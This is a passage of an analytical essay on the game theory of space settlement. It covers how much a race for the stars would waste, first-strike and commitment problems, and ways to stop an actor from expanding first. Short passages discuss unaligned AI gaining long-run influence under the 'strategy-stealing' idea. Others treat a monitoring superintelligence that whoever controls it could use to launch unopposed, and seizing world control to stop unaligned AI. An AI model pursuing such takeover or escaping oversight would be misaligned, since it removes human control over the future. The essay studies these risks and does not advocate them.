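Settlers at the front have to use up some of the resources they find to keep moving. Hanson called this burning the cosmic commons, but he never estimated what fraction they would use up.

The omission came up in 2026, in an online discussion started by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about the far future. Dai thinks space settlement is close to a tragedy of the commons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought rivals would waste only a small fraction of the resources even without negotiating, though he had not looked into it seriously. Another participant, apparently Toby Ord, used to think Hanson was probably right. After spending some time on the question, he put the chance that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources at about 30%.

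He pointed out that Hanson's results are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. Suppose settlers take 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and waste all the light its stars give off in that time. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so they would waste about a hundred-thousandth of the light it ever gives off. If owners could eventually turn the whole star into energy, as Sandberg assumes, the loss would be less than one part in 100 million, because a star only ever converts less than a thousandth of its mass into light. Using up all the planets, asteroids and comets as well would take about 0.2% of the system's mass.

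Settlers would lose much more than this only if they quickly consumed the stars themselves. Dai suggested they might do it with small black holes, which turn the matter they absorb into radiation. Ord thought it would be difficult to use up a star's long-term energy so fast.

### Speed uses very little

Sandberg calculated how much mass a civilisation could sensibly convert into speed. The mass needed is proportional to γ − 1, where γ is the probe's Lorentz factor. One solar system's worth is enough to launch probes at γ = 2. He uses γ = 100 million as an extreme upper limit, because at that speed photons left over from the Big Bang start producing new particles when they hit the probe. Reaching it would take at most 100 million solar systems' worth of mass, or one part in 100 trillion of the stars within reach. The settlers would have to gather that mass from a region 464 times as wide as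 the one that fuels the γ = 2 probes.

Dust and heat would probably stop probes from going anywhere near that fast. Sandberg concludes that his results do not support the view that large-scale settlement will waste significant resources.

He allows that settlers could use up any amount of mass by sending enormous numbers of probes. This makes sense if the trip is so dangerous that almost none survive, or if rivals are already travelling at top speed, so that each extra probe works like another lottery ticket. Dai also emphasized the number of ships. Another participant, who shared Greenblatt's view, had argued that a little more speed gains almost nothing once probes are very close to the speed of light. Dai accepted this, but thought a group could probably still win a larger share by sending more colony ships, with warships to escort them.

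### Locusts and Eudaimonians

Shulman's thought experiment compares the Eudaimonians, who fill star systems with happy lives, with the Locusts, who only want to spread. He argued in 2012 that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand as fast as the Locusts until they reached the most distant galaxies, and only then start using what they had claimed.

The Eudaimonians are at a disadvantage because their probes have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards. A probe already needs an AI system, star maps and a vast technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data, so Shulman guessed that the instructions would add about a billionth to its storage. Since storage is a small part of the probe, the extra data might slow it by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days.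 Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would make a much bigger difference.

The expansion of space puts everything beyond roughly 15 billion light years out of reach, so the race would end long before a speed advantage of one part in a trillion became decisive. In an endless universe without that limit, the slower civilisation would be a trillion light years behind after a trillion trillion light years, and the faster one would have surrounded it. Shulman also expected copying errors to be much rarer in probes than in animals, because computers can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct mistakes.

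He allowed that the Eudaimonians might burn some resources. Early in the race, a civilisation might take solar systems apart to build rockets with a tiny chance of regaining the front. It might even dismantle clusters of galaxies to make telescopes that could advise the settlers ahead. If such projects noticeably increased speed, the Eudaimonians would carry them out too. But speeding up the front gains less as the remaining territory shrinks, and they would have no reason to burn the last places they reached.

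Hanson, commenting on the post, agreed that the strategy could work but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Another commenter doubted that anyone would bother to include the instructions, since a happy galaxy billions of light years away would not benefit its sponsors. Shulman answered that sending the first seeds would take a huge mobilisation, and that people would not be excited to rally around a plan to make Locusts.

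This is a good argument that decent settlers, the Eudaimonians, would not lose to Locusts by much. It is a weaker argument that the race would waste little, because the Eudaimonians keep up by copying whatever the Locusts do on the way. If the race used up half of everything, the Eudaimonians would finish with about half of what was left.

### A contest for one galaxy

Dai described a game to show how rivals might burn a great deal. Two players each own half of a galaxy, worth 0.5 to each of them, and compete for a second galaxy worth 1. If one spends *a* and the other spends *b*, the first player ends up with

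0.5 − a + a/(a + b).

The last term is a contest function, a formula that gives each rival's share of a prize based on how much each spends to win it. As a player spends more, its share grows at a rate of b/(a + b)². When both spend the same amount, this rate is 1/(4a), so each gains by spending more until the rate falls to 1, when each has spent 0.25. They then split the second galaxy equally and end up with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without a contest, each would have 1.

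The result depends on how strongly spending affects the outcome. We can vary this by raising each player's spending to a power *r*, which makes the first player's share aʳ/(aʳ + bʳ). In Dai's game, *r* is 1, and a player who spends ten times as much as its rival gets 91% of the prize. If *r* is 0.1, the same player gets only 56%. Each player now spends r/4, or 0.025.

The waste grows with the number of rivals. If ten players own equal shares of the first galaxy and *r* is 1, each holds 0.1 and spends 0.09 of a galaxy on the race. Each finishes with 0.11, compared with 0.2 under a peaceful division.

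| Contest | Share of its holdings each player spends | Share of everything that the contest destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, r = 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Two players, r = 0.1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Ten players, r = 1 | 90% | 45% |
| Two players, r = 1, prize 10 times what they hold | 100% | 9% |
| Two players, r = 1, prize 100 times what they hold | 100% | 1% |

If the prize is worth 100 times the players' combined holdings, each would like to spend far more than it has, so both spend everything. This destroys only about 1% of the total value of the prize and their holdings. With two players and *r* = 1, the waste is greatest, at a third of the total, when the prize is worth twice their combined holdings. Two powers that used up the entire Sun in a race for the Milky Way would lose one part in 250 billion.

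Greenblatt's view amounts to saying that *r* is low. The diminishing returns to speed do not quite establish this. Going from 0.999c to 0.9999c saves only 90 years on a trip of 100,000 light years, but if the probes are otherwise identical, those 90 years decide who gets the star. A small speed advantage stops mattering only when luck has a larger effect on arrival times. If accidents on the way change arrival times by several centuries, a 90-year lead shifts the odds slightly and *r* is low. If journeys are very predictable, *r* could be well above 1, and at 2 each player in Dai's game would spend everything it has.

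If each probe in the lottery at top speed has the same small chance of arriving first, a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the probes. This is Dai's formula with *r* equal to 1.

A Locust doesn't value the resources it keeps, so it spends its whole 0.5. With *r* at 1, the best reply for a player who does value them is to spend about 0.21, which wins only 29% of the second galaxy. With *r* at 0.1, the best reply is to spend 0.024, which wins 43%, although the Locust has spent twenty times as much. Shulman's optimism therefore seems right if *r* is low, but too strong if extra ships can win territory in proportion to their number.

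### Lobbyists and homesteaders

Dai's game is a standard model of rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a larger share of existing wealth without creating more. The economist Gordon Tullock used this kind of contest in 1980 to study lobbying. If several equally placed firms want a government licence worth a million dollars, and their chances are proportional to what they spend, two firms will spend half a million dollars in total and ten will spend 900,000. This spending doesn't make the licence more valuable. Some of the money spent on lobbying goes to other people, but the energy used to launch a losing probe is lost.

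In 1990, the economists Terry Anderson and Peter Hill wrote about land rushes on the American frontier. When the law gives land to whoever settles it first, people settle before farming pays, because anyone who waits finds the land taken. Suppose a plot will be worth 100 once the railway arrives, and living there before then costs 10 a year. Among identical settlers, somebody will arrive almost ten years early, and by the time the railway comes, their losses will add up to nearly all of the land's value. If just one settler can live there for 5 a year, they can arrive just over ten years early, beat everyone else and still keep about half the value.

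A race to claim resources wastes less of their value when one claimant has a clear advantage, and also when the claimants have little to spend. The first race out of the Solar System would resemble the second case. Two or more powers would share the resources of one star while competing for billions of others, so they could spend only a small fraction of the prize's value on claiming it.

### One jump or many

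After the first race, the winners own much more, and they can race again if there is more to claim. Suppose two rivals play Dai's game repeatedly, and each new prize is worth as much as everything they hold. They destroy 25% of the total in the first round, and after ten rounds they have destroyed almost 50%. With ten equal rivals, the share destroyed after ten rounds is about 85%. If each prize is 100 times what the players hold, the loss stays at about 1% however many rounds they play. These figures assume that players think only about the current round.

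The number of hops therefore matters for waste as well as for frontier selection. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that almost every star is only two or three generations from the Sun, the race has few rounds and enormous prizes. Ord agrees about the Milky Way. He thinks settlers could probably reach every star in it in one or two hops, which would also be more efficient. He is less sure about travel between galaxies. Dai raised the possibility that launches become infeasible or uncompetitive beyond some distance, perhaps ten times the average gap between neighbouring galaxies. Colonies in the middle would then keep finding new targets at the edge of their range, and would want to claim them first.

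The repeated game probably overstates the waste because it lets players spend everything they own in every round, and resources far behind the front are hard to use at the front. If the front moves at 0.99c, even a beam of energy sent from 1,000 light years behind takes 100,000 years to catch up. The settlers could still spend what they had just claimed, but most of the resources in older territory would be left unspent.

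### Using resources too early

The losses discussed so far are the mass and energy that the race destroys. Sandberg worries more that people will use the rest too early. He warns that this could lose a factor of 10³⁰, and that early conflicts could push settlers into it.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations are aestivating, or sleeping through a warm season. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. Even a very efficient computer has to erase bits to correct its errors. At today's background temperature of about 3 kelvin, one joule can erase roughly 4 × 10²² bits. The background will cool for another 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and a joule will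 then erase 10³⁰ times as many. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would gather its fuel now and wait to use it.

If a race destroys 1% of the matter, it destroys 1% of the computing that matter could have supported, whenever the computing happens, so this factor does not multiply the losses in Dai's game. It matters if the race makes owners use the other 99% straight away. An owner who expects to lose a star in a thousand years will not save its energy for a trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues' assumptions include being able to hold territory against rivals and having solved coordination problems. In 2012, Shulman thought defence might rule out very slow plans, but that the owner could at least use the resources quickly for computation. If the aestivation argument is right, doing so would give up almost all the computation that waiting would allow.

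Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) dispute this argument in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They say it assumes that a computer can only get rid of its disorder by dumping it into the background radiation. Today's universe has plenty of other places to put it. For example, an owner with a hot rock and a cold one could run an engine between them, using it to power the erasure of bits and push the disorder into the colder rock until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends on how far the rocks were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of the sky, so waiting gains nothing.

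There would be a reason to wait once a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had evened out every difference within it. Suppose everything it owns is at 300 kelvin. By the formula in the reply, the number of erasures it can then get from a sky at temperature *T* is proportional to

300/T − 1 − ln(300/T).

This is about 94 for a sky at 3 kelvin, and about 10³² for the final temperature. An owner that can still reach more matter can avoid the wait, even if everything it already holds is at one temperature. Bennett and colleagues suggest that it could build a large box, trap some of the background radiation in it and use the box as another cold rock. It could repeat this until no matter was left to take over, and would gain by waiting only after that.

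Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky is an extra incentive to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including the parts that look inert. If they are right, settlers who use resources early need not lose much, but territory is worth more, so there is more reason to race for it. A hurried settler could still lose the later benefit of a colder sky, because nobody can recover rocket exhaust and waste heat released into open space. Haste can also be wasteful because a computer can produce less disorder per step when it runs more slowly. Bennett and colleagues caution that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might undermine both their argument and the one they criticise.

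### Fighting and threats

Ord said a race might be wasteful for a reason Hanson did not model. Rivals might send more and more spacecraft to win the battle for each new settlement, in which case *r* could be high even if speed hardly matters. He did not know whether this would happen, and he thought we are quite ignorant about the whole topic, with no strong arguments either way.

In a separate online discussion, one participant put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, and so estimated that leaving Locust-like settlers unchecked would lose about 20% of the value in expectation. This assumes that everything is lost if attackers have the advantage and nothing is lost if defenders do. Both assumptions are rough, because a victorious attacker may want to use what it captures, and strong defenders still have to use some resources to stay armed.

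Negotiation could prevent much of the waste, since two players in Dai's game would each gain 0.25 by splitting the galaxy peacefully. Greenblatt expects a deal to be fairly easy because he thinks few actors will have values like the Locusts'. A Locust would have no interest in saving resources, so it would gain nothing from such a deal. Dai's concern is that even when a deal is easy, the side that is willing to risk destruction gets better terms. He gives an example with two players, A and B, only one of whom can win:

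- A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual destruction at 0.
- B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0.
- A moves first. It can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both.
- If A passes, B has the same choices, with the 60% chance of winning now going to B. If B passes too, each has an even chance of winning.

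If A passes, B would press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. A can predict this, so passing is worth 1.2 to A, while pressing the button is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders. Nobody presses the button and nothing burns, but B gets the whole prize, because A would rather lose to B than risk destroying them both.

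## When expanding first pays

In Dai's game with the button, B gets the prize because it would take a gamble that A would not. Leaving a settled order is also a gamble. Whether a member takes it depends on what it can expect from the order if it stays, what it could gain by launching, and how likely the others are to respond in time.

### The break-even chance

Suppose an order promises each of two powers half of everything within reach, on Earth and in space. For illustration, say a power that launches early ends up with 0.9 of the total if the other does not respond in time, and 0.3 if it does. The 0.9 is roughly the share of the asteroids that a lead of about three doublings would give the launcher. The 0.3 assumes a race or a fight that leaves each side with that much and destroys the rest.

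Let *q* be the chance that no answer comes in time. For an actor that values resources in proportion to their amount, launching is worth

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q,

which is more than 0.5 when *q* exceeds one third. More generally, if the order promises a share *s*, an unanswered launch wins *w* and an answered launch wins *b*, launching pays when

q > (s − b)/(w − b).

The threshold is sensitive to all three numbers. A power that gets only 40% under the order should launch if it has at least a 17% chance of going unanswered. An equal partner needs a 56% chance if a response would leave it with nothing, but only an 11% chance if a response would leave it with 45%.

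An order that divides only Earth is much less stable. Half of Earth's sunlight is a negligible share of the Sun's output, so on this scale each power gets almost nothing from the order and would gain by launching even if the other side were certain to respond. Such an order can last only if its members expect a fair division of space later or don't much want the resources there.

Whether an actor gains by expanding first depends as much on how it values additional resources as on its odds of success. For some actors, each doubling of resources adds the same value, so going from 0.3 to 0.6 of the total is as good as going from 0.45 to 0.9. Economists model this with a logarithm. Others might have no use for more than 1% of the total. A third kind would rather have a 50% chance of everything than a guaranteed half, and the table represents this preference by squaring the actor's share.

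| How the actor values its share | Chance of no answer at which launching beats a sure half | Smallest share that keeps it at home if that chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Content with 1% | never | 1% |
| By its logarithm | about 46% | 42% |
| In proportion | 33% | 48% |
| By its square | 22% | 55% |

Most people's private wants are probably close to the first two rows. The Eudaimonians, who want as many happy lives as possible, belong in the third, since twice the resources can support twice the lives. Good intentions therefore don't make an actor less likely to launch, and may make it more likely.

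### Why repeated dealings help less

Many agreements between rivals survive without a court because the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose two countries share a fishery, and each takes half of the catch every year. If one cheats, it can take 0.9 of the catch for one year, but the other then retaliates and the cheat gets only 0.3 a year from then on. A country gains by cheating only if it values next year's fish at less than two-thirds of this year's, and few governments are that impatient.

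Now suppose the cheat keeps 0.9 every year, because the first year's catch paid for a navy that the other country cannot challenge. Cheating is then the better choice, no matter how patient the cheat is. An early launch resembles this second case because the gain is large and permanent, and the launcher may have nine times the others' industry by the time they want to retaliate.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) makes the same point with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Meeting every day for years doesn't help, because strategies such as tit-for-tat require a victim who survives to retaliate.

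The comparison is not exact, because a launcher's rivals are still alive and may have years to respond. A new settlement around another star would be vulnerable for some decades, so repeated dealings could still protect an order against slow or distant expansion. They protect least against fast growth close to home, where a few months of doubling can put the launcher out of its rivals' reach.

### Promises the stronger side won't keep

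Fearon asks why states fight, since war destroys things and there should always be a division of the disputed goods that both sides prefer to fighting. He finds two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to agree on one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to lie about it. Or they may have all the relevant information but face a commitment problem, in which at least one of them would have an incentive to break the deal later.

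Two versions of the commitment problem apply to space. The first comes from the advantage of striking first. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division can hold if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. The launch example has the same structure. If each power values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 30% chance that its launch goes unanswered, each needs at least 48% of the resources to stay at home, so any division between 48–52 and 52–48 will hold. At 35%, each needs 51%, which no division can give to both.

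Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused wars by itself. In July 1914, European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but he does not find them reasoning that one side would attack whatever settlement they reached. They had, after all, lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of possible deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous. This offers some reassurance about a post-AGI order, but the ability to claim the Solar System would be new, and the order's members would not have already lived in peace with it for years.

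The second version concerns a shift in power. Robert Powell, another political scientist, develops it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), which models two sides dividing a stream of benefits. Neither can commit to future divisions. Each can use force to lock in a share permanently, but fighting destroys part of the total, and the share each can lock in changes over time. Peace breaks down when the share one side can lock in grows by more in one period than fighting would destroy.

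An example with space industry shows how this works:

1. Two powers are equal. Either could try to settle matters by force, which would destroy a fifth of everything and leave each with 0.4 on average.
2. Before they next negotiate, A's industry will pull ahead by two doublings, making it four times the size of B's.
3. A could then lock in four-fifths of the remaining 0.8, which is 0.64, so it will accept nothing less. That leaves B with at most 0.36.
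4. B can have 0.4 by acting now, so it acts now.

Both would do better if A could guarantee B a lasting 0.45. But even if A offers this sincerely and B believes that A is sincere, both know that A will have no reason to honour the offer once it is four times as strong. If A were going to become only twice as strong, it could lock in 0.53, so B could expect up to 0.47 and would wait.

If industry doubles every month, a two-doubling gap could open between one round of talks and the next, because diplomats work at about the same speed whatever the growth rate. This is probably the strongest reason to think space could break an order that had survived everything else. AI negotiators might be faster, but speed alone would not make A's promise believable.

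In Fearon's version, B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, rather than an attack. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence, and claims that commitment problems significantly increase the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state succeeds. A declining member of a post-AGI order could likewise either launch first or attack the rising power's launch sites on Earth.

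Powell discusses an earlier model of Fearon's in which territory is a source of strength, so each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. But if power changes smoothly, the two sides never fight, because the stronger side makes a series of demands, each just small enough for the weaker side to accept. In Powell's modified version, where fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the total, war requires one side's chance of winning to jump suddenly by at least d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth, that is a jump of 25 percentage points.

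The mining firm that gradually becomes dominant fits this model well. At every stage, its rivals might rather let it have another hundred asteroids than start a fight. The order would end without any launch that anyone could clearly call a defection, and its members would have agreed to each step.

Powell adds that peace can also fail because it is expensive to keep, and a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence forever. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower told his Secretary of State he worried that the indefinite cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union would drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". Suppose that watching for launches and being ready to answer them takes a tenth of each power's share for as long as the order lasts. Staying in the order is then worth 0.45 instead of 0.5, and the break-even chance falls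 from 33% to 25%.

### Fear of the other's first move

A power that would rather keep the order may still launch if it thinks the other is about to. Thomas Schelling studied this in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and either might fire in self-defence.

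The two powers can get into the same position. Suppose both must decide in the same year, and each has a 20% chance of going unanswered if it launches alone. If a power is sure the other will wait, it does better by waiting too, because launching alone is worth 0.42 and keeping the order is worth 0.5. If it is sure the other will launch, it does better by launching too. Both then get 0.3, while a power that waits gets 0.26 on average, because it has a 20% chance of answering too late and getting 0.1.

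Let *p* be the chance that the other launches. Launching is the better choice when

p > (1 − 3q)/(1 − 2q).

If the chance of going unanswered, *q*, is 20%, a power should launch only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to. At 30%, that threshold drops to one quarter, and it falls to zero as *q* approaches one third. An order can therefore look secure because no member wants to launch unless it fears another will, and still collapse over a rumour of a launch.

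Schelling's model showed that suspicions like these don't compound, as he had expected, at least for calculating players who both know the risks. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking through error or madness. If that chance is 20% on both sides, neither chooses to attack. If it is 80%, both do. The threshold is 50%, and each side's fear of the other's fear doesn't change it.

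He describes two ways in which fear could still build up gradually, both of which apply to governments in a crisis. People may act from nerves instead of calculation, so each becomes more likely to attack on seeing that the other is nervous. And a group that decides by vote may have members with different thresholds for attacking, so a slightly higher risk of being attacked brings a few more votes for attacking first.

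Time also adds to the danger. Schelling considers players who take turns, with a small chance of an irrational attack on each turn. If the cumulative chance exceeds the limit, whoever has the first turn attacks at once. In his example, the chance is 2% per turn, and the cumulative chance passes the 50% limit after 35 turns. A settled order that must last for centuries has many turns. But the danger would end if the members divided up everything a surprise launch could win.

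A reasonable objection is that if two powers want to keep the order and worry only about each other's worries, they can talk. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate if that were their only problem, and he notes that Powell had disputed whether Schelling's spiral could arise between rational opponents at all. Talking works while *q* is below one third, because each power then has an interest in waiting if the other does. Above one third, talking doesn't work because each would launch even if it were certain that the other would wait.

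A power may therefore gain from being worse at launching in secret. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can't do business until he has one. In the launch example, a power whose launch has a 40% chance of going unanswered will launch, and a rival who knows this will launch too, leaving each with 0.3. If the power could show its rival that it had cut that chance to 20%, both could keep their 0.5.

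### Who would want to go

Apart from actors that want as much as possible, the most likely defectors are those that expect to decline. Suppose a power holds half now but expects the others to bargain it down to 20% and keep it there. It should treat the order as worth little more than 20%, and it should launch, because even a launch that the others answer would bring it 30%. If it thinks the decline has only a 50% chance of happening, the order is worth about 35%, and it should launch if the chance of going unanswered is above 8%.

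The same applies to factions within a country. In one of Powell's models, the party in power may prefer a war that is bad for the country because winning makes the party more likely to stay in office. Suppose the governing party controls 80% of the country's resources, and would control 20% if it lost power. It has a 50% chance of staying in power under the order, and a 90% chance if it runs a successful space programme. If launching has a 20% chance of going unanswered, it lowers the country's expected share from 0.50 to 0.42 but raises the party's from 0.25 to 0.31. The party breaks even when the chance of going unanswered is about 6%.

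This calculation assumes that a launch helps the party stay in power even if a rival responds. That may be optimistic, because failure in space could make the party lose power.

Distrust has the most striking effect. The analysis so far assumes that each power cares only about its own share, but people also care about what others do with theirs. A member who thinks its rival would use the stars fairly well loses little if the rival gets there first, but one who expects the rival to fill them with misery might regard every star the rival takes as a loss.

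| How an actor values a unit in its rival's hands, if a unit in its own is worth 1 | Chance of no answer at which launching beats staying |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0 | 33% |
| −0.5 | 14% |
| −1 | any chance at all |

In the last row, the rival's half does as much harm as the actor's own half does good, so the equal division is worth nothing to the actor and it has nothing to lose by launching. The table depends on the assumption that an answered launch destroys 0.4 of the total. If a contest only moved resources from one side to the other, the break-even chance would be one third for all these actors except the first kind of saint, who values a rival's share exactly as much as its own and so has no reason to launch.

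Distrust may be the easiest of these motives to acquire by accident. Even if a treaty could give two powers several times what they want, both might still launch because each has come to believe something terrible about the other's plans or the AI systems running the other's industry.

### Copying a successful strategy

Much of the pressure to go first would disappear if anyone could match a successful launcher. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes a general version of this idea for unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals differ from what people want. He supposes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence", or power and resources that they can later use for whatever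 they decide they want.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any move, then pretend to be the second player and use that strategy. The proof does not apply to a contest over the future, where an extra move can hurt.

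If the assumption held for space, an actor with 30% of the world's resources could copy the leaders and end up with about 30% of the stars, so nobody would need to go first. But the actor would have to copy them quickly, because an equal rival that starts four doublings late gets only 6% of a stock that both use up. It would also have to know that the leaders had launched, which they could keep secret.

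In comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected to the word "assumption" because he thought the idea made more sense as a goal to work towards. If copying proved too difficult, he wrote, people might do better to seek a big enough advantage to take over the world and stop unaligned AI from arising, or to get governments to coordinate on stopping it. The first alternative is a problem for a settled order, because a member that doubts it can copy others has a reason to get ahead of them.

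Christiano replied that he had meant it as an assumption for the sake of argument, and agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

Dai also raised an objection about patience. Christiano allowed that actors who care less about the long term will have less influence over it, but he thought this would give unaligned AI only a one-time advantage. Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could make us lose much of the universe's potential value. If two actors have equal resources, and one invests 90% of them in expansion while the other invests 30% and enjoys the rest, the first has three times as much to expand with. The second could copy the first but doesn't want to, and may regret this later. Christiano shared some of the worry, and was particularly concerned about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

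Dai's most important objection, which he pressed in his later exchange with Greenblatt, is that some strategies work only for reckless players. The proof about games assumes that one player's loss is the other's gain, but in a contest that can destroy the prize, both can lose. Only a player who doesn't mind that outcome can credibly threaten it, which is why A surrenders in the game with the button.

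A's surrender also depends on how much it trusts B. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2. If it valued B's victory at only 1.5, it would press the button itself, since a 60% chance of winning is worth 1.8. That would give the careful player a better chance of winning but expose the world to a 40% chance of ruin.

In the launch example, Greenblatt can be right that a deal is easy to reach while Dai is right about who gets the better terms. Suppose one power's utility is the logarithm of its share and the other's is the square of its share, and either would have a 30% chance of going unanswered if it launched. The first, more cautious power will stay at home for a 42% share and the second for 55%, so they can make a deal and nothing burns. But the cautious power gets at most 45%, despite having started as an equal, purely because its rival is more willing to gamble. If the chance of going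 unanswered rises to 35%, the cautious power needs 44% and its rival needs 58%, so no division satisfies both.

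## What could stop an actor from expanding first

If inspectors could cut each power's chance of launching unanswered from 35% to 10%, even a cautious power and a reckless one could agree on a division. The cautious power would agree not to launch in return for about 34% of all reachable resources, and the reckless one for about 40%, which leaves about a quarter to negotiate over. The most direct way to reduce that chance is to control who can launch.

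### Every mine is a launch site

An authority that ran every spaceport on Earth could decide who launched. Such control looks feasible because nobody can hide a large rocket and few countries build them. The Belfer Center reports that when delays to the Ariane 6 rocket left Europe without a launcher of its own, European agencies had to buy flights on SpaceX's Falcon 9.

Industry in space would make this much harder. An asteroid a kilometre across has such weak gravity that anything leaving it at more than about half a metre per second never falls back, and the main belt has more than a million asteroids at least that big. Every mine could therefore serve as a launch site, so the authority would need a trustworthy inspector at each one. The inspectors would have to count machines as well as departures, because a mine that copies its equipment without permission is already expanding.

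A fast launch to another star is harder to hide than a slow one. A probe carrying a 30-gram payload at half the speed of light would have a mass of about three kilograms if it used fusion engines to brake. Even if the probe could withstand a million times Earth's gravity, its launcher would have to push it for 1.4 million kilometres, nearly four times the distance to the Moon. The push would last about 18 seconds and take some 200 times the power that humanity uses now. A gentler push would take less power but a longer distance. An actor that wants to hide its launch therefore probably has to send a slower probe, which gives the others time to catch up.

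Seizing asteroids doesn't require speed, so expansion within the solar system is the easiest kind to disguise. Controls on launches would therefore have to start with the mining industry, long before anyone builds a starship.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI), far more capable than any human, that would monitor the great powers. If it saw a country preparing an invasion, it would warn that country that the attack would fail. If the country attacked anyway, the ASI would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. The same system could presumably monitor asteroid mines, so it might stop an actor from expanding first. But it would have to be stronger than every state, and whoever controlled it could launch without fear of retaliation.

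### Once the probe has gone

Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, consider a group fleeing from those trying to police it. They assume that future groups can expand their manufacturing to use whatever resources they find, and can copy natural processes, including some mental ones. Any reasonably sized space-faring group could then escape or expand fairly easily. It would most likely either flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or spread out and claim as much as possible.

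The arithmetic of a chase shows why the police have to act early. If a probe leaves at speed v₁ and a pursuer follows at v₂ after a delay *h*, the chase lasts

h·v₁/(v₂ − v₁).

The table assumes that the pursuers leave a month late and travel at 0.999c.

| Speed of the fleeing probe | Length of the chase | Distance from the Sun when caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 3 days | 0.01 light years |
| 0.5c | 1 month | 0.08 light years |
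| 0.9c | 9 months | 0.8 light years |
| 0.99c | 9 years | 9 light years |

The slowest probe would barely get out of the Solar System before being caught, while the fastest could land at Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light years away, first. Even these figures are optimistic for the pursuers, because they assume that the pursuing craft are fuelled, waiting and sure of where to go. A coasting probe weighing a few grams is almost invisible, and changing its sideways velocity by one kilometre per second would put it 2.6 million kilometres off its expected path after a month. The fleeing group could also send a thousand probes in different directions, and only one has to survive.

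Torres doubts, in Nautilus, that any government could keep order between stars, and history gives this some support. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) cites the observation that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. Even a radio message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star.

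According to Armstrong and colleagues, a mass expansion could also prevent escape, because police who had already settled the nearby stars could meet runaways there. But to everyone else, sending that force would look just like a launch, and the authority that sent it would itself have expanded first. The members of an order could perhaps send the force jointly, but they would have to trust whatever they sent.

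### Dividing the stars in advance

A division of space resources agreed in advance has to give each party more than it expects to get from a race. Over long distances this is hard once everybody knows who is ahead, because a side with 51% of the resources could reach every star first and would have little reason to settle for half.

An agreement to divide space resources should be easier to reach before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose two powers expect one of them to pull ahead and take 90%, leaving the other 10%, and each thinks it equally likely to be the leader. A power that values its share by its logarithm would swap that gamble for a sure 30%, so two such powers could agree on any split from 30–70 to 70–30. Powers that value resources in proportion to their share would accept an even split, and would prefer it to a race if racing wasted any resources. Of these three types, only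 powers that value the square of their share would refuse to divide the resources, because each would need at least 64% to give up the gamble.

Everyone has a reason to sign an early agreement, but the agreement doesn't give the eventual leader a reason to comply. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on whether competition will decide the future for us, lists several possible remedies for such commitment problems.

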